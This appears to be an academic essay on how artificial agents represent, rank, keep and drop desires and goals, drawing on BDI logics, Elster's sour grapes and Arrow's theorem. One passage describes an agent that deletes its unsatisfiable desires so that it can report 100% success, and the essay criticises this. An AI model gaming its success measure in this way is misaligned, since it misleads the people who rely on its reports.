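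Logically impossible desires are easier to handle. An agent that wants a contradiction to be true can always prove the contradiction false, so it never applies the desire rule. This avoids the collapse that contradictory desires cause in the usual logics of goals.

### What an agent gains by keeping a desire

Thomason's logic allows an agent to keep a desire without acting on it or believing it will come true. The most obvious benefit is that the agent can respond when the obstacle disappears. In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason describe how an agent could do this even if nobody had told it what to watch for. A traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He doesn't know where to buy any and has no time to find out. Later, on his way to an appointment, he passes a drugstore and buys some.

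In their analysis, the traveller has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime. Brushing requires toothpaste, so he derives a desire for toothpaste with the same priority. His plan to buy some fails because he doesn't know where there is a drugstore. He records this missing information as a *lack* and forms a new desire, linked to the original one, to know where a drugstore is. When he sees the drugstore, he has that information, so he can complete the plan and act on it. If he had stopped needing toothpaste in the meantime, the link would have cancelled his desire to find a drugstore as well.

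Ordinary planning programs also work out what they need to achieve a goal, but a BDI agent adopts these subgoals as intentions only when it has a complete plan, which the traveller never had. An agent that discarded its failed plan would walk past the drugstore because nothing in its memory would connect the shop with its teeth.

A desire that an agent cannot satisfy can also help it choose a substitute. If Nadia wants to go to Patagonia for the mountains, she might enjoy a week in the Scottish Highlands instead, but she won't find penguins in the wild there if that is what she wants to see. The agent therefore needs to know why it wanted the outcome, or have some other way to tell which alternatives come close.

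Wassel and Thomason admit that default rules do not provide this. Their example is a dieter who is equally motivated to eat a slice of cheesecake and to keep to his diet. He can't do both, and a low-calorie dessert would be a reasonable compromise. But the rules produce only two extensions, one in which he eats the cheesecake and one in which he keeps to the diet. The low-calorie dessert appears in neither, because he has no desire for it. Alice, who visited her parents because John was away, did have a substitute, but only because she had already put it on her list.

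Keeping unsatisfied desires also lets an agent report what it gave up. Suppose a travel agent's software plans a holiday for a client who wants to see six cities but can only afford four. If the software deletes the desires to see the other two, it can truthfully report that it achieved all its goals. If it keeps them, it can tell the client which cities it left out and why, and the client may decide to spend more. Keyder and Geffner's method produces a similar record, because the finished plan contains a "forgo" step for every soft goal the plan does not achieve.

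Finally, an agent may be able to avoid spoiling an outcome that it cannot bring about. In *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, Braubach and Pokahr use the term *interest goal* for an outcome that an agent would like but can do nothing to pursue, such as a victory for its football team. If the agent believes that none of its actions could bring the outcome about, the interest goal amounts to an unattainable desire. Braubach and Pokahr want agents to keep such goals so that they avoid counterproductive actions. You can't make your brother pass his exam tomorrow, but if you want him to pass, you have a reason not to keep him up all night.

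### What it costs to keep a desire

Holbo (2009) argues in *It's not absurd to desire the impossible* that wishing is enjoyable and has no downside, so we might as well wish for whatever we like. A commenter on Holbo's post replied that wishing for one thing often keeps people from acting on other wishes. An artificial agent would also need memory to store its wishes and computation to check whether it could now satisfy any of them. Thomason expects that, outside small examples, there could be too many potentially relevant desires for anyone to enter by hand.

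In Braubach and Pokahr's design, the amount of computation an agent uses to check for plans can vary. In the older BDI systems they discuss, an agent gives up a goal when it runs out of applicable plans. Braubach and Pokahr add a *paused* state, in which the agent keeps the goal but stops looking for plans. The programmer can set the search to resume after a fixed delay, when a certain belief becomes true, or when another part of the program triggers it.

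They tested this with software agents that trade books. A buyer that cannot find a book at an acceptable price tries again every ten seconds until it succeeds or reaches a deadline. With a deadline a day away, it could try 8,640 times. Trying again makes sense because the buyer gradually raises the price it will accept, and new sellers may appear. A seller just waits for buyers to contact it. An agent that wanted pi to be rational would never have reason to check whether pi had become rational, because that cannot change.

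A bigger risk is that a desire the agent can't satisfy will keep it from satisfying others. In Braubach and Pokahr's system, a paused goal still counts as active, so it can stop the agent from pursuing less important goals that conflict with it. They consider this an advantage, and it could help a seller that would otherwise give away its only copy of a book. But the robot at the research station values the sample more than the parcel and has time for only one errand. If it paused its goal of fetching the sample, it might wait at the closed bridge until dark instead of delivering the parcel.

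The system can handle the sample better by letting an agent *suspend* a goal it currently can't pursue and reactivate the goal when circumstances change. The robot would then remember the sample but remain free to deliver the parcel.

A suspended desire can still lead to wasted effort if the agent too readily believes that the obstacle has gone. Each trip to a bridge that is still closed uses time and battery power. The planning filter guards against trips based on wishful thinking, but it can't correct a false belief caused by a faulty sensor.

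### Sour grapes

Another way to avoid these problems is to stop wanting what one cannot have. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and says they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster asks when this kind of adjustment is irrational.

The fox may have come to *believe* that the grapes are sour. If so, he has made a mistake, because he learned nothing about their taste by failing to reach them. This mistake is closely related to wishful thinking, since he holds the belief because it makes his failure easier to bear. The harder case is a fox who has no false beliefs about the grapes but no longer wants them.

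Elster thinks the change is suspect if it happens without the fox being aware of it, as a way of relieving his frustration. He contrasts it with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. He also contrasts it with learning. Someone who has tried living in a city and disliked it will probably not want to return just because a job there becomes available, whereas the fox may well want the grapes again as soon as they are within reach.

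The idea of direction of fit seems to support Elster, since Lauria and Deonna explain it by saying that changing a desire "simply because it is frustrated would be wrong". The desires of the bereaved support him too. If a widower stopped wanting his wife back as soon as he remembered that death is irreversible, we would wonder how much he had loved her rather than admire him for being rational.

However, direction of fit shows only that frustration is not *evidence* against a desire. There may still be practical reasons to get rid of the desire. Suppose Nadia spends every evening looking at pictures of glaciers and feeling miserable. If she could stop wanting to go to Patagonia, she would be happier and would not miss out on anything she could have had. Losing the desire would serve her further aim of being content.

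Unplanned adjustments can be defended too. People rarely decide what to like, so if every desire that arose without deliberation were irrational, hardly any desires would be rational. Consider a dancer who loses the use of her legs and gradually comes to care less about dancing and more about singing. She did not choose this change, and it happened because she could no longer dance. But she has no false beliefs about dancing, and if she is glad of the change when she reflects on it, it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

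This is a good defence of the dancer, but it does not answer Elster's political worry. If people who have long been denied something stop wanting it, a government that measures their welfare by how many of their desires are satisfied will conclude that they are doing well. The designers of a machine could make the same mistake. Suppose an agent has three desires, satisfies one, and reports a success rate of 33%. If it then deletes the two it cannot satisfy, its success rate rises to 100%, although nothing else has changed. The designers can prevent this by measuring success against the original list.

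Deleting a desire is also risky if the obstacle might disappear. Nadia might lose nothing by it, because she might be happy at home by the time her employer relented. But when an agent's desire stands for what somebody else wants, that person still wants it after the agent deletes the desire. If the robot deletes its desire for the sample when the bridge closes, its operator will still want the sample when the bridge reopens.

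## Desires that conflict with one another

Once the bridge reopens, the robot at the research station can fetch the sample or deliver the parcel, but it doesn't have time for both. Each desire is now attainable on its own, so the robot can no longer choose between them by setting aside an unattainable one, and it needs another way to decide. A designer might also wonder whether the robot should have had both desires at all, since an agent with conflicting beliefs usually has something wrong with it.

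### Conflicting beliefs

If Nadia believes that her flight leaves on Monday and also that it leaves on Tuesday, at least one belief is false. Beliefs should match the world, and the world can't match both. Her desire for a trip also conflicts with her desire for a flat, but neither desire is mistaken.

Inconsistent beliefs are not always irrational. A writer may believe every sentence in her long book and also believe that it contains an error somewhere, because she knows how often authors make mistakes. These beliefs can't all be true, but it is hard to say which one she should give up. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. Still, if she found out which sentence was false, she would have to stop believing it. Desires are different, because nothing Nadia could learn about her finances would show that one of hers was false.

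Agents should also resolve conflicts between beliefs differently from conflicts between desires. Thomason imagines an agent that wants the top of block *c* to be clear. It has one reason to believe that block *a* is on *c* and another to believe that block *b* is, but only one of them can be. Each belief supports a different plan. Thomason warns against choosing the plan with the higher utility, because that plan may rest on the false belief. It would be better to get more evidence or, if a failed attempt would do no harm, to try one plan and then the other. When desires conflict, it makes sense to choose the plan with the better outcome.

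### Regret

Bernard Williams gives another reason to distinguish the two kinds of conflict in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). His main subject is conflict between moral obligations, which he thinks is more like conflict between desires than conflict between beliefs. Deciding that one of two conflicting beliefs is true means giving up the other, but someone who decides to act on one of two conflicting desires may still have the other, and may feel it as regret. Williams concludes that choosing between desires is not like discovering that one of them was mistaken. Suppose Nadia's employer had granted her leave and she had chosen to save for the flat anyway. She might be sorry to miss Patagonia without thinking that she had made the wrong choice.

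One reply is that a state can survive correction and still be at fault. A stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. A former smoker may miss cigarettes for years while believing that she never had a good reason to smoke. So the fact that Nadia's desire survives doesn't show that nothing was wrong with it. Williams could answer that the stick's appearance misrepresents its shape, whereas Nadia has got no fact wrong. I think this answer succeeds, but it depends on the difference in direction of fit, which regret illustrates but does not prove.

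A decision theorist could add that Nadia needs no leftover desire to feel regret. She only has to remember that the trip would have been worth a lot. But the total value of each option would not be enough to explain her regret. Someone who takes $20 instead of $10 has nothing to regret, since the $20 will buy anything the $10 would have bought, whereas the flat will not let Nadia see the glaciers she would have seen on the trip. To represent what she has lost, an agent would have to record what was good about each option as well as how good it was overall.

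Governatori and colleagues take the opposite view of rejected desires. In one of their examples, a rule makes visiting John Alice's first choice for Saturday. John is ill, so a second rule gives her the desire not to visit him or, failing that, to keep the visit short. She hasn't seen him for a long time, so she gives the first rule priority. Governatori and colleagues say it would then be irrational to conclude that she also desires not to visit him. Their logic deletes that desire, but the second rule still gives her the goal of a short visit. If she could not decide which rule had priority, neither would give her a preferred outcome.

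### The hiker's two plans

Thomason's hiker has a conflict between desires that her beliefs do not resolve. She is soaked from the rain and would like to change into dry clothes, but to do that she must walk home, which means two extra hours of walking that she would like to avoid. She can walk home and change, or hike on and stay wet.

Both plans are feasible, so both pass the planning filter that removes wishful thinking. Thomason's logic returns both without choosing between them. He doesn't consider this a defect, because he thinks we should expect a logic only to make the alternatives clear. To choose, the hiker has to compare the discomfort of wet clothes with the inconvenience of the walk.

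Thomason suggests multiattribute utility theory, which scores each option on several scales and combines the scores. He thinks it works best when similar decisions recur, suitable scales exist, and the trade-offs depend little on context. He therefore doubts that it would solve the hiker's problem well, though it could help an agent that faced the same kind of choice every day.

### Four ways to choose

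Suppose the hiker has also promised to meet a friend at a hut further along the trail. If she walks home, she gets dry clothes but breaks her promise. If she hikes on, she stays wet but keeps her promise and avoids the extra walk. Dry clothes are worth 8 to her, avoiding the walk is worth 5, and keeping the promise is worth 4. Four methods of choosing give different results:

| Method | What the hiker does |
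|---|---|
| Fixed order among kinds of motive, obligations before desires | Hikes on |
| Ranked goals, dry clothes first | Walks home |
| Graded possibility and desirability | Walks home, if that is possible enough |
| Weighted utilities | Hikes on |

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with separate sets of rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. It lists fifteen types of conflict within and between these sets. The agent resolves conflicts between sets by ranking them in a fixed order. Of the 24 possible orders, the paper considers only the six that put beliefs first, since any other order would allow wishful thinking. It calls an agent *social* if it ranks obligations above desires, and *selfish* if it ranks desires above obligations.

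The agent first draws all the conclusions it can from its belief rules. It then applies one rule from the next set and goes back to its beliefs to work out the consequences. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already concluded. A social hiker therefore adopts the aim of reaching the hut, realises that she will have no dry clothes there, and skips her desire for them. A selfish hiker who put dry clothes ahead of her other desires would walk home.

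Tracing the consequences before choosing is a strength of this design. In another example that Broersen and colleagues discuss, Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but he cannot do both. If he isn't going to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, Al would seem very unreliable if he said nothing. Rejecting one obligation can create another, much as rejecting a desire can leave Nadia with regret. An agent that compared only the two tasks would miss the obligation to tell Bob.

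A fixed order ignores how much is at stake. A social hiker would keep a trivial promise even if she were dangerously cold. A fixed order also doesn't resolve conflicts within a set. *BOID** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. Both motives are obligations, so the designer has to rank the two rules individually, and the original architecture does not represent why one ranks higher. Pandžić and colleagues add rules that state a purpose, such as helping the child *in order to* save a life. This makes the agent's reasons explicit, but something still has to rank saving a life above keeping a promise.

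**Ranked goals.** Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, rank individual goals instead of kinds of motive. The goals they rank can conflict, so they are desires in the sense used here. The agent starts with *C*, the set of all futures compatible with what it knows. It then takes its desires in order of priority. If *G* is the set of futures that satisfy the next desire, the agent replaces

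*C* with *C* ∩ *G*, provided that some future belongs to both sets.

If no future in *C* satisfies a desire, *C* stays unchanged and that desire is marked inactive. In the paper's example, an agent wants always to be rich, to get a PhD and always to be happy, in that order. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so it pursues wealth and happiness and skips the PhD. The agent keeps the PhD on its list, so if it learned that it could not stay rich, it would pursue the PhD and give up on being happy.

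Khan and Lespérance say that their method maximises the agent's utility. This would be true if each desire were worth more than all the lower-ranked ones together, but the hiker's desires don't meet that condition. Under the method, no number of lower-ranked desires can outweigh a higher one. Dry clothes come first on her list, so she walks home, gaining 8 and giving up 9.

**Graded possibility and desirability.** *An integrated possibilistic framework for goal generation in cognitive agents* (Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2010) treats both beliefs and desires as matters of degree. An agent can regard one outcome as more possible than another without assigning probabilities. Rules derive an outcome's desirability from the agent's current mental state, so dry clothes could be more desirable on a cold day than on a warm one. This partly answers the complaint by Dignum and colleagues that weights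 are usually fixed.

Suppose the hiker gives dry clothes a desirability of 0.8, avoiding the walk 0.5 and keeping her promise 0.4. She gives getting home before dark a possibility of 0.7 and reaching the hut a possibility of 1. A simple rule is to discard any plan whose possibility is below some minimum, then choose the plan that achieves the most desirable single outcome. She walks home if the minimum is 0.5 but hikes on if it is 0.8, and she has no obvious way to set it. If the desirability grades only rank the outcomes, she also cannot add 0.5 and 0.4 to find out whether avoiding the walk and keeping her promise are together better than dry clothes.

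**Weighted utilities.** If she can add the values, hiking on is worth 5 + 4 = 9 and walking home is worth 8, so she hikes on. Any risk of not getting home before dark makes hiking on even better. This method considers everything she cares about, but it relies on numbers she may not have. If avoiding the walk were worth 3 instead of 5, she should walk home. Adding the values also assumes they do not affect one another, but she might enjoy meeting her friend much less in wet clothes.

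### Three sellers and one book

The shopping agent described by Dignum and colleagues has $50 and owes Amazon $40, eBay $35 and a broker $28 for the same book. It cannot pay any two of the sellers, because the two smallest debts, to the broker and eBay, total $63. It can pay any one of them, even if it also has to pay Amazon's $10 cancellation fee.

| Seller the agent pays | Total cost | Other penalties |
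|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Damage to public reputation on eBay; hassle with the broker |
| eBay | $35 + $10 = $45 | Hassle with the broker |
| Broker | $28 + $10 = $38 | Damage to public reputation on eBay |

Dignum and colleagues suggest that an agent choosing between two options should take the one supported by at least two of its three sources of motivation: its desires, its obligations and the norms of its society. If obligations and norms both conflict with its desires, for example, the agent should comply with them, because other agents might otherwise punish it and make its goals harder to achieve. The rule always gives an answer as long as each source supports one of the two options.

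With three sellers, the agent's desires favour the broker, norms favour eBay and, if the $10 fee is the worst penalty, its obligations favour Amazon. In that case, no seller has the support of two sources, so the rule gives no answer. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also say at one point that the rule would lead the agent to pay eBay. That would be right only if the agent's desires or obligations favoured eBay too.

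Ranking obligations, desires and norms in a fixed order does give an answer, but the answer depends on the order. A *dutiful* agent, as Dignum and colleagues call it, puts obligations first and pays Amazon. A *hedonistic* agent puts desires first and pays the broker, and an agent that puts norms first pays eBay.

The agent could instead compare the sellers two at a time, but this requires complete rankings, and Dignum and colleagues give only the first choices. The total costs complete the ranking for desires. For obligations, the agent can reasonably treat damage to a public reputation as worse than hassle. For norms, we can suppose that the broker ranks above Amazon, because Amazon's terms allow a customer to cancel for a fee, whereas letting the broker down breaks a promise.

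| Source of motivation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | Broker | Amazon | eBay |
| Obligations | Amazon | eBay | Broker |
| Norms | eBay | Broker | Amazon |

Two of the three sources now rank the broker above Amazon, two rank Amazon above eBay, and two rank eBay above the broker, so whichever seller the agent pays, a majority ranks another seller above it.

### Arrow's theorem for a single agent

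The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of problem. In *Social Choice and Individual Values*, first published in 1951, he asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman extended his result in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (1991). As Dignum and colleagues explain, the result applies to any attempt to combine several rankings, even if they all belong to one agent. For an agent's motives, the conditions are:

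- **Collective rationality:** the separate rankings, whatever they are, determine one consistent overall ranking.
- **Pareto principle:** if one motive favours A over B and no motive favours B over A, A ranks above B overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each motive ranks A against B.
- **Nondictatorship:** no single motive decides the overall ranking regardless of the others.
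- **Conflict resolution:** if any motive ranks A against B, the overall ranking does too.

Each condition looks reasonable, but no method can meet all five for every possible set of rankings. Every method therefore has to give something up:

| Method | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Return all feasible plans, as for the hiker | Conflict resolution |
| Take the first choice of two sources out of three | Conflict resolution, when all three differ |
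| Take a majority vote on each pair of options | Collective rationality, since the result may be a cycle |
| Put kinds of motive, or individual goals, in a fixed order | Nondictatorship |
| Give each option points for its place in each ranking | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Use graded desirability or utilities on a common scale | Collective rationality, since strengths matter as well as rankings |

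The points method shows why independence matters. Suppose the shopping agent gives a seller two points for each motive that ranks it first and one for each that ranks it second. All three sellers get three points. If the eBay sale then falls through, only two sellers remain and a first place is worth one point, so the broker beats Amazon by two points to one. The agent now prefers the broker to Amazon because the eBay sale fell through, although each of its motives ranks those two sellers as it did before.

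Khan and Lespérance's method gives up nondictatorship, since the highest-priority desire that the agent can satisfy always prevails. Arrow's theorem does not require this, because each desire in their method only divides futures into those that satisfy it and those that do not. When all rankings are this simple, an agent can meet all five conditions by counting how many desires each future satisfies. The hiker would then hike on, since that satisfies two desires and walking home satisfies one. But she would be treating every desire as equally important, which defeats the purpose of prioritizing them.

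A common scale includes information that the rankings leave out. Suppose that the hassle with the broker is as bad as losing $1 and the damage to the agent's reputation as bad as losing $5. Paying Amazon or eBay then costs the equivalent of $46, and paying the broker costs $43, so the agent should pay the broker. If the damage to its reputation is instead as bad as losing $9, paying Amazon costs $50, eBay $46 and the broker $47, so the agent should pay eBay. The fee is the worst penalty and the hassle the mildest in both cases, so a method that used only the rankings would have to treat the two cases alike.

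These figures also show that giving each source of motivation one vote can count the same consideration twice when motives overlap. Paying the broker is $3 better than paying Amazon in both cases, so Amazon is never the best choice. Amazon came first for obligations because the agent would avoid the cancellation fee, but the ranking for desires is based on total costs, which already include that fee.

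Arrow considered only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare how much different people gain or lose. Such comparisons are less of a problem within a single agent. The hiker may find it hard to say whether she minds the cold more than the walk, but the question makes sense. Nondictatorship may also matter less, because a desire for dry clothes can't be treated unfairly the way a voter can. But some of an agent's motives represent the interests of other people. If the shopping agent always put its user's desire to save money first, it would break its promises to eBay sellers and brokers whenever that was cheaper.

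## When an agent should give up a goal

Once the shopping agent has chosen a seller, it should not start again every time a price changes. Van Zee and colleagues give an example of an agent that changes course too easily. Bobby is a household robot whose owner sends it out for beer. On the way it meets the owner's partner, who tells it to go home and clean. Just before it starts mopping, a friend asks it to clear the snow off a car. Bobby always turns to the latest request, so it finishes nothing. The owner still wants the beer and Bobby can still buy it, so it has no good reason to give up the errand. Bobby needs *dropping conditions*, which specify the changes in belief or motivation that should make an agent abandon a goal.

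### Persistent goals

The best-known dropping conditions come from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who describe an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when it can drop the goal. They call a goal that meets their conditions a *persistent goal*. Suppose Nadia takes a weekend job to earn £5,000 towards her deposit. According to the version of the definition in Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, earning the money is a persistent goal if:

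1. she believes that she has not yet earned £5,000;
2. she has the goal of earning it at some point;
3. she will keep this goal until she believes either that she has earned £5,000 or that she never will.

Levesque and colleagues call such an agent "fanatically" committed, and the lottery case that Dignum and colleagues mention shows why. Suppose Nadia wins £50,000. She has still not *earned* £5,000, and she still could, so if she is fanatically committed, she will keep working every weekend for money she no longer needs.

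The *relativised* version of the definition adds a third way out. Let p be the outcome and q the agent's reason for keeping the goal. Write BEL for what the agent believes, GOAL for what it has as a goal, ◇p for "p will be true at some point" and □¬p for "p will never be true". The agent has a persistent goal that p, relative to q, if

BEL(¬p), and GOAL(◇p), and GOAL(◇p) continues until BEL(p) or BEL(□¬p) or BEL(¬q).

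If q is "I need the money for a deposit", then after her win Nadia believes q is false, so she can leave the job.

She has to choose q carefully. If she also took the job for the company, the lottery win removes only one of her two reasons. An agent that had recorded only the deposit as its reason could then drop a goal it still had reason to pursue. The definition can cover both reasons if q is "I need the money *or* I enjoy the company", which is false only when both are gone.

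The definition also specifies when an agent *may* drop a goal, but not always when it must. An agent that comes to believe p impossible must drop the goal, because its goals have to be consistent with its beliefs. But if Nadia stops believing q and keeps the weekend job for another ten years, she still satisfies the definition. A designer who wants the agent to stop in such cases has to add a rule that it drops a goal when it no longer has a reason for it.

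Persisting with a goal is also different from pursuing it. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, discuss a problem that Munindar Singh found in the original theory, which assumes that no agent persists with a goal forever. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal, never wrongly believes the outcome has come about, and never comes to believe the outcome is impossible. It must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only when it believes the outcome has come about. Since that belief will be true, the theory implies that the outcome must come about even if the agent does nothing. Creel and colleagues avoid this result by adding the assumption that agents do not put off acting indefinitely.

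When agents share a goal, one of them may have to tell the others before giving it up. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, A and B. A has agreed to lead the way until B knows how to get home, but then realises that he has no idea where B lives. He can no longer have the goal of leading B home. If his commitment ended there, he could speed off and leave B puzzled. Under their definition of a joint commitment, however, A acquires a new persistent goal of making sure that both drivers know the plan has failed. Similarly, if B recognises his own street, he has to signal to A before he turns off.

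### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff treat intentions as separate from goals and define three strategies for keeping them.

| Strategy | When the agent may drop an intention | If success becomes impossible | If Nadia wins the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps the intention | Keeps working |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | May drop the intention | Keeps working |
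| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the outcome as a goal | May drop the intention, because an agent cannot have a goal it believes unachievable | May stop, if earning the money is no longer her goal |

In this logic, an agent can intend only what it believes it can achieve, so a blindly committed agent must keep believing it can succeed for as long as it has the intention. This rules out an agent that learns it will fail and keeps trying. Another axiom requires the agent to give up every intention eventually, and Rao and Georgeff prove that it will therefore come to believe it has succeeded. If its beliefs are always true, it will succeed. Otherwise, it may be deceiving itself.

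According to Rao and Georgeff, a fanatically committed agent corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and relativised commitment corresponds to open-minded commitment under the same condition. The match is not exact. Suppose Nadia hears a rumour that the shop where she works at weekends may close. She no longer believes that she can earn the £5,000 there, but she doesn't believe that she can't. A single-minded agent may then give up the goal, whereas a fanatically committed agent has to keep it until it is convinced that the goal is impossible.

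Open-minded commitment looks like the best of the three. It lets Nadia stop intending to earn the money once she no longer has that goal, but it doesn't specify what should make her drop the goal. She still needs to know what the goal was for in order to decide that.

### The thirsty agent

*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) describes a thirsty agent that goes to a shop to buy a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water, so the agent should give up on the soda and buy water.

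Some BDI programming languages can make agents give up goals too early or too late. In AgentSpeak, an agent may drop an entire intention as soon as it cannot take the next step, so it might leave the shop having given up on quenching its thirst. In CANPLAN, an agent keeps a goal until it succeeds or a failure condition written by the programmer becomes true, so it might wait in the shop indefinitely for a soda delivery. It is too committed to the soda because it treats getting soda, a means of quenching its thirst, in the same way as quenching its thirst.

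Sardina and Padgham revise CANPLAN so that the agent looks for the smallest change that will let it continue:

1. When it cannot buy soda from the shelf, it first checks whether it has another way to get soda, such as a vending machine outside.
2. If it has none, it moves up to the goal that the soda was for, quenching its thirst, and checks whether there is another way to achieve that.
3. Water will do, so it drops the goal of buying soda and adopts the goal of buying water.
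4. If there had been no water either, it would have kept its original plan and waited, since it would have nothing better to switch to.

An agent in the revised language provably drops a goal only if it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal's failure condition is true, or if the goal was a means to a higher one that has succeeded, has failed or can be pursued in another way. For example, if a friend hands the agent a glass of water on its way to the shop, it drops the goal of buying soda because it is no longer thirsty.

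The lottery case has the same structure. Nadia's goal of earning £5,000 was a means to having a deposit, and she now has one. An agent that stores the link between the two goals will leave the weekend job without consulting any desire.

Single-minded commitment doesn't reliably solve the soda case, because the agent may still be able to get soda if it waits long enough. Rao and Georgeff find a mixed strategy particularly interesting, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, but this doesn't reliably solve the case either. Such an agent could decide to give up the goal of quenching its thirst, but as long as it kept that goal, it would keep trying to get soda until it no longer believed it could.

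An agent can also suspend a goal, as the robot could with the rock sample while the bridge was closed. Sardina and Padgham's language does not allow this, but *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) defines dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming a goal as separate operations. *Resisting, Recognizing, and Returning* (Moshontz and Hoyle, 2020) points out that researchers have tended to treat human persistence as continuously resisting the urge to give up, whereas in everyday life people pause and resume their goals many times. If Nadia stops saving for three months to pay for dental treatment, she hasn't given up on the flat.

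### Whether the reason has to be a desire

We can now test the claim that desires explain when an agent should persist. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent should keep a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal, believes it cannot, or no longer has a supporting reason for the goal.
2. To apply these conditions, it needs to know what its supporting reasons are.
3. Supporting reasons are desires.
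4. So the agent needs desires to know when to persist.

Two of the three conditions in the first premise need only beliefs. The thirsty agent can find out that it has bought the soda, or that there is no soda to buy, without knowing why it wanted any. But it does need to know exactly what would count as success. Creel and colleagues give the example of a lumberjack chopping down a tree. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, he could not intend two identical chops in a row, because an agent cannot have the persistent goal of having done what it has just done. The solution is to give each chop its own outcome, a cut deeper than the last. Creel and colleagues conclude that an agent should intend an action for the sake of a desired outcome. But the outcome here is just a goal, and the lumberjack needs no further desire for each cut.

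The second premise holds for the remaining condition. The lottery and soda cases show that an agent without a record of what its goals are for will sometimes pursue them pointlessly.

The third premise is where the argument fails, because other records can do the same job:

| What the goal was for | Example | When the agent should drop the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A desire | Nadia saves because she wants a flat | She no longer wants one |
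| A higher goal | The agent buys soda to quench its thirst | It is no longer thirsty, or water is easier to get |
| An instruction | Bobby fetches beer because its owner asked | The owner cancels the order |
| A utility | The robot delivers a parcel worth 10 | Something else becomes worth more, after costs |

The reason for a goal can even be an assumption about the world. In another of van Zee and colleagues' examples, Bobby intends to cook dinner on the assumption that its owner's friends are coming. Bobby isn't certain they are, but if it learns they aren't, it should drop its plans to cook and to buy the ingredients.

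A defender of desires can reply that higher goals only postpone the problem. Nadia works to earn money for a deposit on a flat, but this series of goals has to end somewhere. If the goal at the top has no supporting reason, the third dropping condition never applies to it, and the agent is fanatical about that goal. In Sardina and Padgham's language, for instance, a rule can give an idle robot the goal of cleaning a dirty room. The robot will keep this goal until the room is clean or the failure condition that the programmer chose, such as having other work, becomes true. If everyone who used the room moved out, the robot would still clean it, unless the failure condition covered that case.

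This is a good argument that the agent needs something above the goal that can change even while the goal is still unachieved and possible. A desire can change in this way, since people stop wanting things, but so can an instruction, since whoever gave it can withdraw it. For a robot that works for somebody else, an instruction may be better, because the robot's own desire for a clean room might outlast its owner's. A defender of desires could reply that Bobby must at least want to do what its owner asks. That is true in the thin sense of "desire", but it adds nothing to the rule that Bobby follows instructions.

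### Desires that fluctuate

Bratman's theory of intention suggests a different objection. So far we have considered what should make an agent drop a goal, but we also need to explain why it keeps one, and desires seem too changeable to do that. Someone's desire for a flat may be strong on Monday and weak on Friday, so any stability in her plans has to come from her intention. We can compare the two views in four cases.

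**A fading desire.** In January, Nadia badly wants a flat. In March she is bored with saving, and in April, after a row with her landlord, she wants a flat as much as ever. If her goal depended on how strongly she felt each month, she would cancel her standing order in March and set it up again in April. Her intention to save explains why she doesn't. A defender of desires can reply that Nadia still wants the flat in March, since she would be delighted if someone gave her one, and is only less excited about it. That is plausible for a dull month, but suppose that over two years she comes to prefer renting. If her intention never responded to this change, she would keep saving for something she no longer wants. Her desire explains why she should eventually stop, and her intention explains why she shouldn't reconsider every month. Neither view specifies how long her interest has to stay low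 before she should treat the change as permanent.

The robot at the research station wants two rock samples, each worth 20. They are 10 metres away in opposite directions, each metre of travel subtracts 1, and there is time to fetch only one. If the robot sets off towards the left sample, its desires are still equal, so they cannot explain why it should keep going. Bratman would say that its intention explains this, while a decision theorist would point to its progress. After one metre, the net value of the remaining trip is 20 − 9 = 11 for the left sample and 20 − 11 = 9 for the right. The gap grows from 2 to 4 after another metre, so the robot has an increasing incentive to continue.

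This works if the robot's estimates are steady. But suppose that after one metre the sample on the right suddenly looks worth 23. Going to the right then seems better by 12 to 11, so the robot turns round. If the estimate falls again once the robot is back where it started, the robot has travelled two metres for nothing and could do the same thing again. An agent that switches only when the alternative is much better would avoid this. Dignum and colleagues define commitment in this way, as an agent's resistance to changing its current attitudes. The case therefore supports Bratman, although a designer could get the same result by including a penalty for switching in the agent's utility function.

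**Rising costs.** Nadia can save £400 a month and needs a deposit of £9,600, so she expects to have it in two years. Then house prices rise and she needs £24,000, which will take five years. She hasn't got the deposit, she can still get it and she still wants a flat, so none of the three dropping conditions applies. But giving up may well be sensible. Dignum and colleagues allow for this when they say that a goal can become less motivated because it costs more. To apply this, Nadia has to know *how much* she wants the flat compared with whatever else she could do with the money. Neither a yes-or-no record of her reason nor her intention includes that information. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it would be better to give an agent a changing set of priorities and let it drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. They could also handle the case by making q "a deposit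 costs less than £20,000", but Nadia would have to choose the figure in advance.

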